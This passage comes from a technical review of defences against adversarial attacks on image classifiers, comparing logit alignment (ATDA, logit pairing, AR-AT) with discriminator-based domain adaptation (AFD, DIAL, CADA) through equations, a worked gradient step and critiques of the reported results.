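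This is one experiment on an easy dataset, and a similar penalty has done better. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, penalised differences between clean and attacked logits on MNIST, again with a classification loss on clean images only. Their network kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 random restarts of PGD, against 88.0% for adversarial training. The poor result on MNIST may therefore be due partly to the choice of layer or settings.

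### ATDA

Training on FGSM takes much less computation than training on PGD, but the resulting networks often fail against iterative attacks. Song, He and colleagues tried to fix this with a method called ATDA in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018). FGSM moves pixels by the full budget, so its images lie on the edge of the allowed region and training never covers the interior. Song and colleagues treated this gap as a domain adaptation problem with too few target-domain examples, and hoped that aligning the two domains would make up for the shortage.

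ATDA aligns logits. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the vector of $k$ logits for image $x$, one per class, and let $B$ and $B'$ be the clean images in a training batch and their attacked copies. The first term, correlation alignment, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{k^2}\left\| \mathrm{Cov}(\varphi(B)) - \mathrm{Cov}(\varphi(B')) \right\|_{1} .$$

The covariance matrix shows how much each logit varies and how each pair of logits varies together. The term sums the absolute differences between the matrices for clean and attacked examples, so minimising it makes the spread and shape of the two groups more similar.

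Maximum mean discrepancy pulls their centres together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMD}} = \frac{1}{k}\left\| \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\varphi(x) - \frac{1}{|B'|}\sum_{x' \in B'}\varphi(x') \right\|_{1} .$$

In its general form, this measure can compare the averages of many functions of the data, so it can detect almost any kind of difference. ATDA's version compares only the average logits.

Matching means and covariances would be enough if the logits followed a normal distribution, as Song and colleagues assume. But logits from a good classifier tend to form one cluster per class, and neither term checks that attacked cats end up near clean cats. Song and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add a margin term that uses the labels:

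$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \frac{1}{(k-1)(|B|+|B'|)} \sum_{x \in B \cup B'} \sum_{j \ne y} \mathrm{softplus}\left( \|\varphi(x) - c_y\|_1 - \|\varphi(x) - c_j\|_1 \right).$$

Here $\mathrm{softplus}(u) = \ln(1+e^u)$, and $c_j$ is the centre of class $j$, a running average over both clean and attacked images. The term pulls each image towards the centre of its own class and pushes it away from the others. An image at distance 2 from its own centre and 5 from another contributes about 0.05 for that pair of centres. With the distances reversed, it contributes about 3.05.

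The full loss adds the cross-entropy on clean images, the cross-entropy on attacked images, and one third of the sum of the three alignment terms. When Song and colleagues removed components in turn, the mean and covariance terms accounted for most of the gain. The margin term helped less consistently, perhaps because the cross-entropy on attacked images already uses their labels.

In the original tests, ATDA resisted iterative attacks much better than plain FGSM training. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the FGSM-trained network had 88.8% accuracy under FGSM but only 7.4% under PGD. ATDA had 78.2% under FGSM and 68.6% under PGD, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 85.5% compared with 90.9%. ATDA also brought the average logits for clean and PGD images much closer together, with a discrepancy of 0.019 compared with 2.909, even though FGSM was the only attack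 used in its training.

On CIFAR-10, ATDA reached 84.8% accuracy on clean images and 58.1% under PGD, compared with 86.2% and 49.5% for FGSM training. The perturbation budget was 4/255, half the usual size.

Song and colleagues also added their three terms to PGD training. Accuracy under PGD rose from 53.0% to 60.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.0% to 30.9% on CIFAR-100, but fell by one percentage point on Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, training failed with or without the extra terms.

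### Later tests of ATDA

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, found that ATDA's robustness depended heavily on the learning rate. When they lowered it, accuracy on MNIST under 30-step PGD fell from 54.75% to 1.23%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 96.37% to 98.03%. They also plotted the features of an ATDA network in two dimensions. Images from FGSM, the attack used in training, overlapped with clean images of the same class. Images from an iterative attack formed a separate group, so the invariance learned in training did not extend to that attack.

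Liu and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, argue that a lower learning rate should reach at least as good a solution, so ATDA's loss must be at fault. That doesn't strictly follow, because a network can have several solutions with similarly low loss, and some may be more robust. But if two networks can both reach a low ATDA loss and differ this much under PGD, a low loss is poor evidence of robustness.

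Levi and colleagues re-tested ATDA on CIFAR-10 with a larger network and the usual budget of 0.031. It had 76.91% clean accuracy, 43.27% under 20-step PGD and 40.08% under AutoAttack. Ordinary adversarial training did better on all three, with 85.10%, 56.28% and 51.52%. ATDA was also about ten points behind on attacks neither network had trained on, with 66.25% against 76.82% under $L_2$ PGD with a budget of 0.5. The original 58.1% was for a budget half as large, so the lower PGD score doesn't contradict it. The comparison with adversarial training is stronger evidence against ATDA, because ATDA was meant to generalise better.

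### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used a pairwise penalty on the logits. Adversarial training teaches a network that a cat and its attacked copy belong to the same class, but gives no indication that the copy is more like its original than like any other cat. Logit pairing adds that information:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \left\| \varphi(x_i) - \varphi(x_i') \right\|_2^2 ,$$

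where $J$ is the adversarial training loss, on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and $m$ is the number of images in the batch.

Kannan and colleagues made their main claim about ImageNet, where earlier defences had almost no robustness against strong white-box attacks. They used targeted attacks, which try to make the model predict one particular wrong class, with a budget of 16/255 and at most ten steps. They reported 27.9% accuracy with logit pairing and 3.9% with their own PGD adversarial training alone.

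Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Increasing PGD from the default 20 steps to 100 lowered the model's accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, targeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong class for 98.6% of images. Under an untargeted attack, where any wrong class counts as success, accuracy was 0.1%.

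Plots of the loss around individual images help explain the difference. For some images, the loss surface was lower and bumpier near the original than in an undefended network, so gradient steps made slower progress. The attack needed more steps but still succeeded. A pairwise penalty can encourage such a surface, because a network can lower the penalty either by becoming robust or by making the training attack stall close to the original image, where the logits have hardly changed.

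Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but told Engstrom and colleagues privately that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore does not come from directly re-testing the network that scored 27.9%. The released model was also trained with a classification loss on clean images only, whereas the paper mainly recommends a mixture of clean and attacked images.

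Mosbach and colleagues tested that mixture and also trained networks on attacked images alone. They ran PGD for at least 200 steps with 100 or more restarts. The table gives the resulting robust accuracy.

| Dataset | Images in the classification loss | Without pairing | With pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half attacked | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| MNIST | All attacked | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Half attacked | 7.3% | 10.5% |
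| CIFAR-10 | All attacked | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Half attacked | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | All attacked | 16.3% | 16.5% |

The CIFAR-10 scores are low partly because the budget was 16/255, twice the usual size. Pairing added 1.7 to 4.1 points when half the images were clean, but when all were attacked it either added almost nothing or lowered the score. Mosbach and colleagues used 1,000 test images, so differences of a point or two may be chance. They add that even the larger gains might come from a distorted loss surface that their attack could not fully overcome.

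Kannan and colleagues also proposed clean logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar logits to two random clean images, usually from different classes. It needs no attacks during training, yet seemed to make networks robust on MNIST. This apparent robustness came mostly from gradient masking. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, a network trained this way had 62.4% accuracy under PGD with default settings, but 4.1% when PGD used more steps, larger steps and 10,000 restarts.

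### Why the penalty can interfere with classification

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, looked for reasons why pairwise penalties reduce clean accuracy. They began with a plain version,

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \gamma\,\mathrm{Dist}(z, z') ,$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and attacked features and $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between them. They identified two problems.

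They call the first one "gradient conflict". Training adds the penalty's gradient to the gradient of the classification losses. If the two point in opposing directions (their dot product is negative), a step that reduces one loss tends to increase the other. In the plain version, the cosine similarity between the two gradients stayed near zero, and more than 40% of parameters were in conflict. These figures alone are weak evidence, because unrelated gradients would also have a similarity near zero and would conflict on about half of the parameters.

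The penalty moves the attacked features towards the clean ones, which removes the effect of the attack, but it also moves the clean features towards the attacked ones, which can damage them. If a clean cat image has a feature value of 2 and its attacked copy has 1, the penalty pulls both towards 1.5. In a second, more convincing experiment, Waseda and colleagues trained with each half of the penalty separately. The penalty conflicted strongly with classification when it moved only the clean features, and the conflict largely disappeared when it moved only the attacked ones. They therefore use a stop-gradient, which treats the clean features as constants when computing the penalty's gradient. In the cat example, the penalty then leaves the clean feature at 2 and moves only the attacked one.

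The other problem comes from batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations using their mean and variance. During training it computes these from the current batch, and at test time it uses running averages. If a batch mixes clean and attacked images, its mean and variance fit neither group well. Waseda and colleagues therefore use separate batch normalisation layers for clean and attacked images during training, with all other weights shared. At test time, every image goes through the layers for attacked images, so the method doesn't require detecting which images were attacked.

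The effect of each change on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

| Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Yes | No | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| No | Yes | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Yes | Yes | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient alone removed most of the conflict but made both accuracies slightly worse. For both network sizes on both CIFAR datasets, separate normalisation improved both accuracies while hardly changing the conflict. The evidence for the normalisation problem is therefore stronger. With separate normalisation, adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by one to five points in all four cases but changed AutoAttack accuracy by less than 1.5 points.

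Batch normalisation strongly affected accuracy. The finished network had 87.93% accuracy on clean images and 52.13% under PGD. When Waseda and colleagues switched it to the batch normalisation layers for clean images and left every other weight unchanged, clean accuracy rose to 92.84% and accuracy under PGD fell to 1.98%.

The complete method, AR-AT, also has a predictor, a small two-layer network $h$ that estimates the clean features from the attacked ones. The penalty becomes $\mathrm{Dist}(h(z'), \mathrm{sg}(z))$, where $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient. Waseda and colleagues added the predictor to stabilize training, since the attacked features change from one step to the next. The predictor also relaxes the invariance requirement, because $z'$ no longer has to equal $z$ as long as $h$ can recover $z$ from $z'$.

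AR-AT mainly improves clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it had 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.25% and 48.54% for TRADES. With the larger WideResNet-34-10, it had 90.89% and 50.77%, compared with 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100 with the larger network, AR-AT's clean accuracy was 15 points higher than that of TRADES, but its robust accuracy was almost three points lower. Averaging the weights over training raised AR-AT's AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 to 54.03%, but the same technique raised the score of another defence, NuAT2, from 51.27% to 54.76%.

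Greater invariance doesn't seem to explain these gains. Waseda and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features near the end of the network. It was 0.9985 with the plain penalty, 0.9693 for TRADES, 0.9450 for AR-AT and 0.9423 for adversarial training, which has no invariance penalty. AR-AT did better than the plain penalty on both clean and attacked images, even though its clean and attacked features were hardly more alike than those of adversarial training.

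The same two remedies also helped TRADES, whose penalty acts on the outputs. They raised its clean accuracy from 81.25% to 85.62% and left its AutoAttack score almost unchanged. They may be harder to apply to transformers, which normally use layer normalisation. Layer normalisation computes its statistics separately for each input, so clean and attacked images never share them. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether separate normalisation layers would help transformers.

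## Training a discriminator against the feature extractor

ATDA's first two terms use only the means and covariances of the logits. A domain discriminator isn't limited to fixed statistics like these. Because it keeps training alongside a feature extractor that is trained to fool it, it can learn to detect a new difference once an old one disappears.

AFD, DIAL and Class-Aware Domain Adaptation (CADA) all work this way, and each adapts a method from ordinary domain adaptation. CADA appeared a month before AFD.

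### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, built a network from three parts: a feature extractor with weights $\theta_f$, a label classifier with weights $\theta_y$, and a domain discriminator with weights $\theta_d$. Half of each training batch consists of labelled source images and half of unlabelled target images. Let $L_y$ be the classification loss, which uses only the source images, and $L_d$ the discriminator's loss, which uses both. The objective is

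$$E(\theta_f, \theta_y, \theta_d) = L_y(\theta_f, \theta_y) - \lambda\, L_d(\theta_f, \theta_d).$$

The extractor and the classifier minimise $E$, while the discriminator maximises it. Since $L_d$ has a minus sign, maximising $E$ over $\theta_d$ makes the discriminator better at telling the domains apart, and minimising it over $\theta_f$ makes the domains harder to tell apart. Training looks for a saddle point, where neither side can gain from a small change to its own weights. With learning rate $\mu$, the updates are

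$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right), \qquad \theta_y \leftarrow \theta_y - \mu \frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta_y}, \qquad \theta_d \leftarrow \theta_d - \mu \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_d}.$$

Only the factor $-\lambda$ is unusual. Standard software minimises one loss over all the weights, so without this factor, training would make the extractor's features for the two domains easier for the discriminator to tell apart.

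Ganin and Lempitsky solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the backward pass before it reaches the extractor. The discriminator comes after the layer, so its gradient keeps the normal sign. No real function behaves like this, because a function that leaves its input unchanged has a slope of 1. The layer has no weights, takes a few lines of code, and allows ordinary backpropagation to make all three updates at once.

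Early in training, the discriminator has learned little and its gradient is mostly noise. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore raised $\lambda$ gradually, using

$$\lambda_p = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10p}} - 1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The weight starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through.

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a later paper on the method, moves the weight $\lambda$ from the layer to the domain loss, so the layer multiplies the gradient by −1. The extractor's gradient is unchanged, but $\lambda$ now also scales the discriminator's gradient. If $\lambda$ starts near zero, the discriminator also learns slowly at first.

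### One gradient step

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, one for shape and one for texture, and the extractor outputs a single feature, $z = a \cdot \text{shape} + b \cdot \text{texture}$. Both numbers are +1 for a clean cat. The attack cannot change the shape, but it flips the texture to −1. With $a = b = 1$, the clean cat has $z = 2$ and the attacked cat has $z = 0$.

The classifier gives "cat" the probability $\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. This is 0.88 for the clean image. The discriminator gives "attacked" the probability $\sigma(1 - z)$, which is 0.27 for the clean image and 0.73 for the attacked one. In this example, $\lambda = 1$, the learning rate is 0.5, and the classification loss uses only the clean image.

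The derivative of the cross-entropy classification loss with respect to the logit $z$ is the predicted probability minus the true value, which here is $0.88 - 1 = -0.12$. The derivatives with respect to $a$ and $b$ are also $-0.12$, because shape and texture are both +1.

The discriminator's errors are +0.27 on the clean image and −0.27 on the attacked one. Its logit falls as $z$ rises, so the derivatives with respect to $z$ are −0.27 on the clean image and +0.27 on the attacked one. Shape is +1 in both images, so the two contributions to the gradient for $a$ cancel. Texture has opposite signs in the two images, so the contributions to the gradient for $b$ add up to −0.54.

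| | Shape weight $a$ | Texture weight $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient of the classification loss | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Gradient of the domain loss | 0 | −0.54 |
| The same gradient after reversal | 0 | +0.54 |
| Total gradient | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| New value | 1.06 | 0.79 |

The clean feature is now 1.85 and the attacked feature 0.27, so the gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 1.58. Without the reversal, $b$ would have risen to 1.33 and the gap would have grown to 2.66.

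The classification loss alone raises both weights, because shape and texture both predict the class of a clean image. The reversed gradient lowers only the weight on texture, the feature the attack can change. In the same backward pass, the discriminator takes an ordinary gradient step and becomes more sensitive to $z$, as the coefficient of $z$ in its logit goes from −1 to −1.27.

### AFD: three updates for each batch

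AFD begins each batch by running PGD against the current network. Bashivan and colleagues then make three separate updates.

The first is ordinary classification, which updates the extractor and the label classifier to lower the cross-entropy on the clean images, with a learning rate of 0.1.

Next comes the discriminator, also with a learning rate of 0.1. It outputs a score $D(z, y)$ that should be positive for clean features and negative for attacked ones, given the true class $y$. Its loss over a batch of $m$ images is

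$$L_D = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ \mathrm{softplus}(-D(z_i, y_i)) + \mathrm{softplus}(D(z_i', y_i)) \right],$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy written in terms of the score.

The last update changes only the extractor, to lower

$$L_F = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{softplus}(-D(z_i', y_i)).$$

This is the loss the discriminator would have on attacked images if they were labelled "clean". Lowering it moves attacked features to where the discriminator gives high scores. The learning rate for this update is 0.5, five times that of the other two updates. Bashivan and colleagues chose these rates by grid search on 5,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images.

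AFD trains its label classifier on clean images only. In adversarial training, the classifier trains on attacked images, so it can move its decision boundary to include attacked cat images. AFD's classifier doesn't adjust its boundary to attacked images, so it labels an attacked cat image correctly only if the extractor puts the image's features on the same side of the boundary as those of clean cat images. Training uses the labels of attacked images only to construct the attack with PGD and as an input to the discriminator. If the discriminator misses a difference between clean and attacked features, no other part of the loss corrects the resulting errors.

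Bashivan and colleagues see an advantage in training against a discriminator. Adversarial training and TRADES lower the loss on particular attacked images, whereas AFD makes it harder for a discriminator to recognise attacks. This could protect against any other attack that the same discriminator would have recognised.

The extractor's loss also uses only attacked images, so it pulls attacked features towards clean ones but not directly the reverse. Waseda and colleagues use a stop-gradient to get the same effect with a pairwise penalty. Clean features still change in AFD because both kinds of image pass through the same weights.

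The discriminator has three fully connected layers of 512 units each (64 for MNIST), followed by a projection layer that brings in the class. In the usual form of this layer,

$$D(z, y) = (w + e_y) \cdot h(z),$$

where $h(z)$ is the output of the earlier layers, $w$ is a weight vector shared by all classes and $e_y$ is a learned vector for class $y$. This gives each class its own boundary between clean and attacked features without needing ten or a hundred separate discriminators.

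AFD normalises the features so that the extractor cannot make them harder to tell apart just by shrinking them all. It also applies spectral normalisation to the discriminator, which limits how sharply each layer's output can change with its input.

### DIAL: one loss with gradient reversal

DIAL keeps gradient reversal and also trains on attacked images directly. Let $\ell_d(x)$ and $\ell_d(x')$ be the discriminator's cross-entropy on a clean image and on its attacked copy. Levi and colleagues give two forms of the loss. The CE form classifies the attacked image:

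$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y) - r\left[\ell_d(x) + \ell_d(x')\right].$$

The KL form compares the two outputs, as TRADES does:

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(f(x')\,\|\,f(x)) - r\left[\ell_d(x) + \ell_d(x')\right].$$

Here $\lambda$ weights the robust term, and $r$ is the reversal weight, which Ganin and Lempitsky called $\lambda$. The reversal weight starts small and rises gradually to its full value as the classification losses settle. On CIFAR-10, the CE form uses $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 2$, and the KL form uses $\lambda = 6$ and $r = 4$. On MNIST, Levi and colleagues used $r = 0.1$, at least twenty times smaller, so a weight chosen for one dataset may be far too large or too small for another.

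The minus sign in these formulas can lead to a mistake when implementing DIAL. The published pseudocode minimises the whole loss with respect to all the weights, including the discriminator's. Taken literally, this would train the discriminator to give wrong answers, so the extractor would no longer be trained against a discriminator that tries to tell the domains apart. The paper's text makes clear that $r$ belongs in a gradient reversal layer, which changes the sign of the gradient for the extractor only. In code, the domain losses should therefore be added, because the layer already reverses the sign.

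Levi and colleagues point out that DIAL's discriminator, which doesn't use class labels, could also learn from unlabelled images, though they leave this for future work.

### Class-Aware Domain Adaptation

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Class-Aware Domain Adaptation for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, gave the discriminator a second task. It has four fully connected layers and two outputs, which share every layer except the last. One output, $h_d$, separates clean features from attacked ones, and the other, $h_c$, predicts the class of the attacked images.

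The full loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{CE}(h_c(z'), y) + \lambda_2\, L_{\text{ada}},$$

with both weights at 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and $\lambda_2$ raised to 1 for CIFAR-100. The domain term uses squared errors where AFD and DIAL use cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{ada}} = (h_d(z) - 1)^2 + h_d(z')^2 .$$

A good discriminator outputs 1 for clean features and 0 for attacked ones, which makes this term zero. The discriminator should therefore minimise the term and the extractor should maximise it. The paper reverses these roles, probably by mistake, since it also describes the discriminator as separating the two domains. In practice, Hou and colleagues train the discriminator and extractor by switching the domain labels, much as AFD does.

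As in AFD, the main label classifier trains only on clean images. But in CADA the extractor also receives a classification gradient from attacked images, through the auxiliary head $h_c$. This trains the extractor to keep attacked cats apart from attacked dogs. Whether attacked cats end up on the cat side of the main classifier also depends on the domain term, because the main classifier and $h_c$ have different weights. After training, the whole discriminator, including $h_c$, can be discarded, and the main classifier handles all test images.

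| | AFD | DIAL | CADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels in the discriminator | As an input | None | As a second output, for attacked images |
| Training against the discriminator | Separate updates | Gradient reversal | Switched domain labels |
| Domain loss | Cross-entropy or Wasserstein | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Main classifier's output on attacked images | Not in the loss | In the loss | Not in the loss |

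### Class labels and the depth of the discriminator

In theory, giving AFD's discriminator class labels helps because it can then detect a swap between cats and dogs. To test whether the labels help in practice, Bashivan and colleagues changed the discriminator and measured accuracy on MNIST under PGD with the usual budget of 0.3.

| Discriminator | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| One layer, with class labels | 85.96% |
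| Three layers, without class labels | 90.73% |
| Three layers, with class labels | 97.03% |

With a three-layer discriminator, adding the labels raised accuracy by 6.3 points. With labels, going from one layer to three raised it by 11.1 points, so depth mattered more on this dataset. A one-layer discriminator can find only differences that a flat boundary reveals, so the extractor can fool it without removing other differences. The one-layer discriminator still did better than the roughly 80% accuracy that Bashivan and colleagues got from a direct pairwise penalty.

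The middle row also shows that a swap is not inevitable. Nothing in that network's loss ruled one out, because it trained its classifier only on clean images and its discriminator without labels. Its accuracy still reached 90.73%, which would have been impossible if many attacked images had ended up among the wrong classes. However, this comparison used an easy dataset and a single attack, and Bashivan and colleagues did not repeat it on CIFAR-10.

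Hou and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training networks with only the domain output or only the class output. Each output alone made the network much more robust than ordinary training did, and the two together worked best. The class output alone did noticeably worse under the basic iterative method (BIM) than under PGD, while the domain output alone gave similar results under both. They conclude that the defence generalises across attacks because of the domain output.

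That conclusion depends on BIM and PGD being substantially different attacks. According to the paper, the main difference is that PGD starts from a random point. Yet adversarial training scored 33.18% under BIM and 48.96% under PGD on CIFAR-10, with the same budget and number of steps. A 16-point gap between such similar attacks suggests that the PGD test was too weak, or that the two attacks ran with different settings. The full CADA network scored 71.31% under BIM and 71.59% under PGD. Hou and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, so it's unclear how much of this robustness is real.

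### Separate updates or gradient reversal

Gradient reversal needs one backward pass for all three parts of the network, while separate updates let each part have its own loss and learning rate. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) compares the two approaches outside adversarial defence. Its method trains two classifiers to disagree on target images and the extractor to make them agree. The original procedure had three steps and required choosing the number of extractor updates. Gradient reversal reduced this to one step, removed that setting and performed at the same level on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel.

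Neither Bashivan and colleagues nor Levi and colleagues tested both procedures on the same defence. AFD and DIAL differ in too many other ways for us to tell from their scores which procedure works better.

The number of discriminator updates has little effect on training time. On CIFAR-10 with two V100 graphics processors, an epoch (one pass through the training images) took 31% longer for AFD than for adversarial training, and 4% longer than for TRADES. Bashivan and colleagues explain that generating the attacks takes most of the time in all three methods. The discriminator is small, and each of its updates uses features that take little computation compared with a multi-step PGD attack. Levi and colleagues say DIAL's training time is comparable to that of the methods they tested, but give no figures.

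### Ordinary or Wasserstein loss

Gradient reversal works poorly when the discriminator is very confident. Suppose the discriminator gives an attacked feature a score of $D = -5$, which corresponds to a 99.3% probability that the image was attacked. Its loss on that image is $\mathrm{softplus}(D)$, whose slope is $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$. Reversing the gradient changes its sign but not its size, so the extractor gets almost no signal when its features are easiest to recognise as attacked. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey of learning with few labels, notes this vulnerability to vanishing gradients.

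AFD's extractor loss, $\mathrm{softplus}(-D)$, has a slope of −0.993 at the same point, about 148 times larger in magnitude. Ganin and Lempitsky had described this alternative in an appendix. They expected it to give stronger gradients early in training if the domains were very different, but saw no significant improvement in their experiments.

The Wasserstein version of AFD drops the softplus function and uses the scores themselves:

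$$L_D = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[-D(z_i, y_i) + D(z_i', y_i)\right], \qquad L_F = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D(z_i', y_i).$$

The discriminator now learns to make the average score of clean features as much higher as possible than that of attacked ones. Without a limit on its slope, it could do this by multiplying all its scores by a large number. The extractor's loss always has a slope of −1 with respect to the score. (The paper's appendix prints the clean feature in $L_F$. This is probably a misprint, because raising the scores of clean features would help the discriminator.)

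On CIFAR-10, the Wasserstein version had 59.38% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.35% for the ordinary one. Bashivan and colleagues suggest that the Wasserstein loss may do better because it avoids vanishing gradients when the discriminator becomes too good, and because it avoids collapse to a limited set of features. The first reason is not fully convincing, because the ordinary version already uses a loss whose slope stays close to 1 then. However, the gradient could still vanish inside the discriminator, between its score and the features.

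Most of the advantage also disappeared under AutoAttack, a stronger test. The Wasserstein version had 37.33% accuracy and the ordinary version 34.46%, so a gap of 15 points shrank to less than three. On CIFAR-100, the gap fell from 4.3 points under PGD to 1.7 under AutoAttack. The Wasserstein loss still looks like the better choice for robustness, though it lowered clean accuracy by about one point on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100.

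### Attacked images in the classification loss

Hou and colleagues argue that keeping attacked images out of the main classifier's loss protects clean accuracy and reduces overfitting to the training attack. Their best evidence is from CIFAR-100, where CADA had 67.81% clean accuracy, compared with 72.46% for ordinary training and less than 60% for adversarial training and TRADES. CADA and TRADES had almost the same accuracy under PGD.

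AFD also excludes attacked images from its classifier's training, but it benefits less. On CIFAR-10, its Wasserstein version had 85.95% clean accuracy, compared with 85.92% for adversarial training. DIAL's CE form does train its classifier on attacked images, yet it had 89.59% clean accuracy, compared with 85.10% for adversarial training. Each comparison is between networks in the same paper, and together they suggest that a defence can improve clean accuracy without excluding attacked images. The clean classification loss that DIAL and AFD both include, and that the adversarial training in DIAL's comparison lacks, may matter more.

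DIAL's classification loss also includes attacked images, so if its discriminator fails, the method is still close to TRADES or adversarial training. If AFD's discriminator fails, the method reduces to ordinary training on clean images, which gives almost no robustness. AFD therefore depends much more on its discriminator, and its results are better evidence of what a discriminator can do alone.

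### What the discriminator adds to DIAL

The discriminator's contribution to DIAL is easy to measure by setting $r = 0$ and training again. Levi and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 for both forms of the loss and for a third version that adds adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. The table gives the improvement, in percentage points, from including the discriminator.

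| Version of DIAL | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| CE | +1.82 | +2.5 |
| KL | +0.33 | +1.87 |
| AWP | +0.55 | +0.83 |

The discriminator improved both accuracies in every version. The last figure may be too low, though, because the paper's main results table gives 61.10% for DIAL with AWP and 59.27% for TRADES with AWP, a difference of 1.83 points.

The largest gain, 2.5 points for the CE form, needs careful reading. Levi and colleagues say that removing the discriminator from this form leaves standard adversarial training. But it leaves

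$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x'), y),$$

which still trains on clean images. The adversarial training baseline in their main table uses only the attacked ones. The two have quite different results. Subtracting the reported gains from the scores of the full network gives about 87.8% clean accuracy and 51.8% under PGD for the CE form without a discriminator. The baseline in the main table has 85.10% and 56.28%.

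Adding clean images to adversarial training therefore seems to lower robust accuracy by about 4.5 points, and the discriminator recovers a little over half of that. The full CE form reaches 54.31% under PGD, which is still two points below adversarial training, but its clean accuracy is 4.5 points higher.

The KL form is easier to interpret because removing its discriminator leaves TRADES. The ablation used only PGD, but the main table also includes AutoAttack, under which DIAL scored 53.75% and TRADES 53.08%, a gain of 0.67 points. With AWP, the gain was 0.61 points. Both gains are larger than the variation between training runs, which Levi and colleagues put at less than 0.2 points, but they are about a third of the PGD gains in the same table.

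Even these small gains may not come entirely from the discriminator. The TRADES scores in that table match those published by its authors and by Croce and Hein to within 0.01 points. If Levi and colleagues reused the published network or its scores, other differences in training could account for part of the gap.

### An overpowered discriminator

If clean and attacked features are far apart at the start, the discriminator can separate them perfectly before the extractor has made any progress. Ganin and Lempitsky met a related problem when adapting a network from MNIST to SVHN. The MNIST-trained network produced strongly separated features for the two datasets, and domain-adversarial training brought no improvement. From SVHN to MNIST, where the features initially overlapped more, it raised accuracy on MNIST from 59.19% to 71.07%. They think this difference in overlap probably explains the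 results.

Raising the reversal weight gradually weakens the extractor's signal early on, which protects against a discriminator that hasn't yet learned anything but doesn't solve the problem of an overconfident one. AFD's loss for the extractor, the Wasserstein loss and spectral normalisation all address overconfidence more directly. Making the discriminator smaller would also weaken it, but in the MNIST ablation a one-layer discriminator gave much lower robustness.

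Ganin and Lempitsky found that domain adaptation without target labels tended to succeed when the classifier's error on the source was low and the discriminator's error was high, and they recommend monitoring both. Since a high discriminator error can also come from poor training, a better check for a defence is to freeze the finished extractor and train a new, larger discriminator from scratch. If the new discriminator easily separates clean from attacked features, the extractor has only learned to fool the one it was trained with.

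### Collapse to a few dimensions

An extractor can also make domains harder to tell apart by discarding most of the information in its features. Image generators trained against a discriminator can fail in a similar way, called mode collapse, where they produce only a few kinds of image. In a defence, the equivalent would be that the features of attacked images vary along only a few directions.

AFD's features have fewer dimensions than those of other networks, but its paper gives two different sets of figures. Bashivan and colleagues measured this by counting the principal components needed to account for 99% of the variance in the features of the test images. The main text gives 6 for MNIST, 9 for CIFAR-10 and 76 for CIFAR-100, while a table in the appendix gives 9, 12 and 304.

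| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
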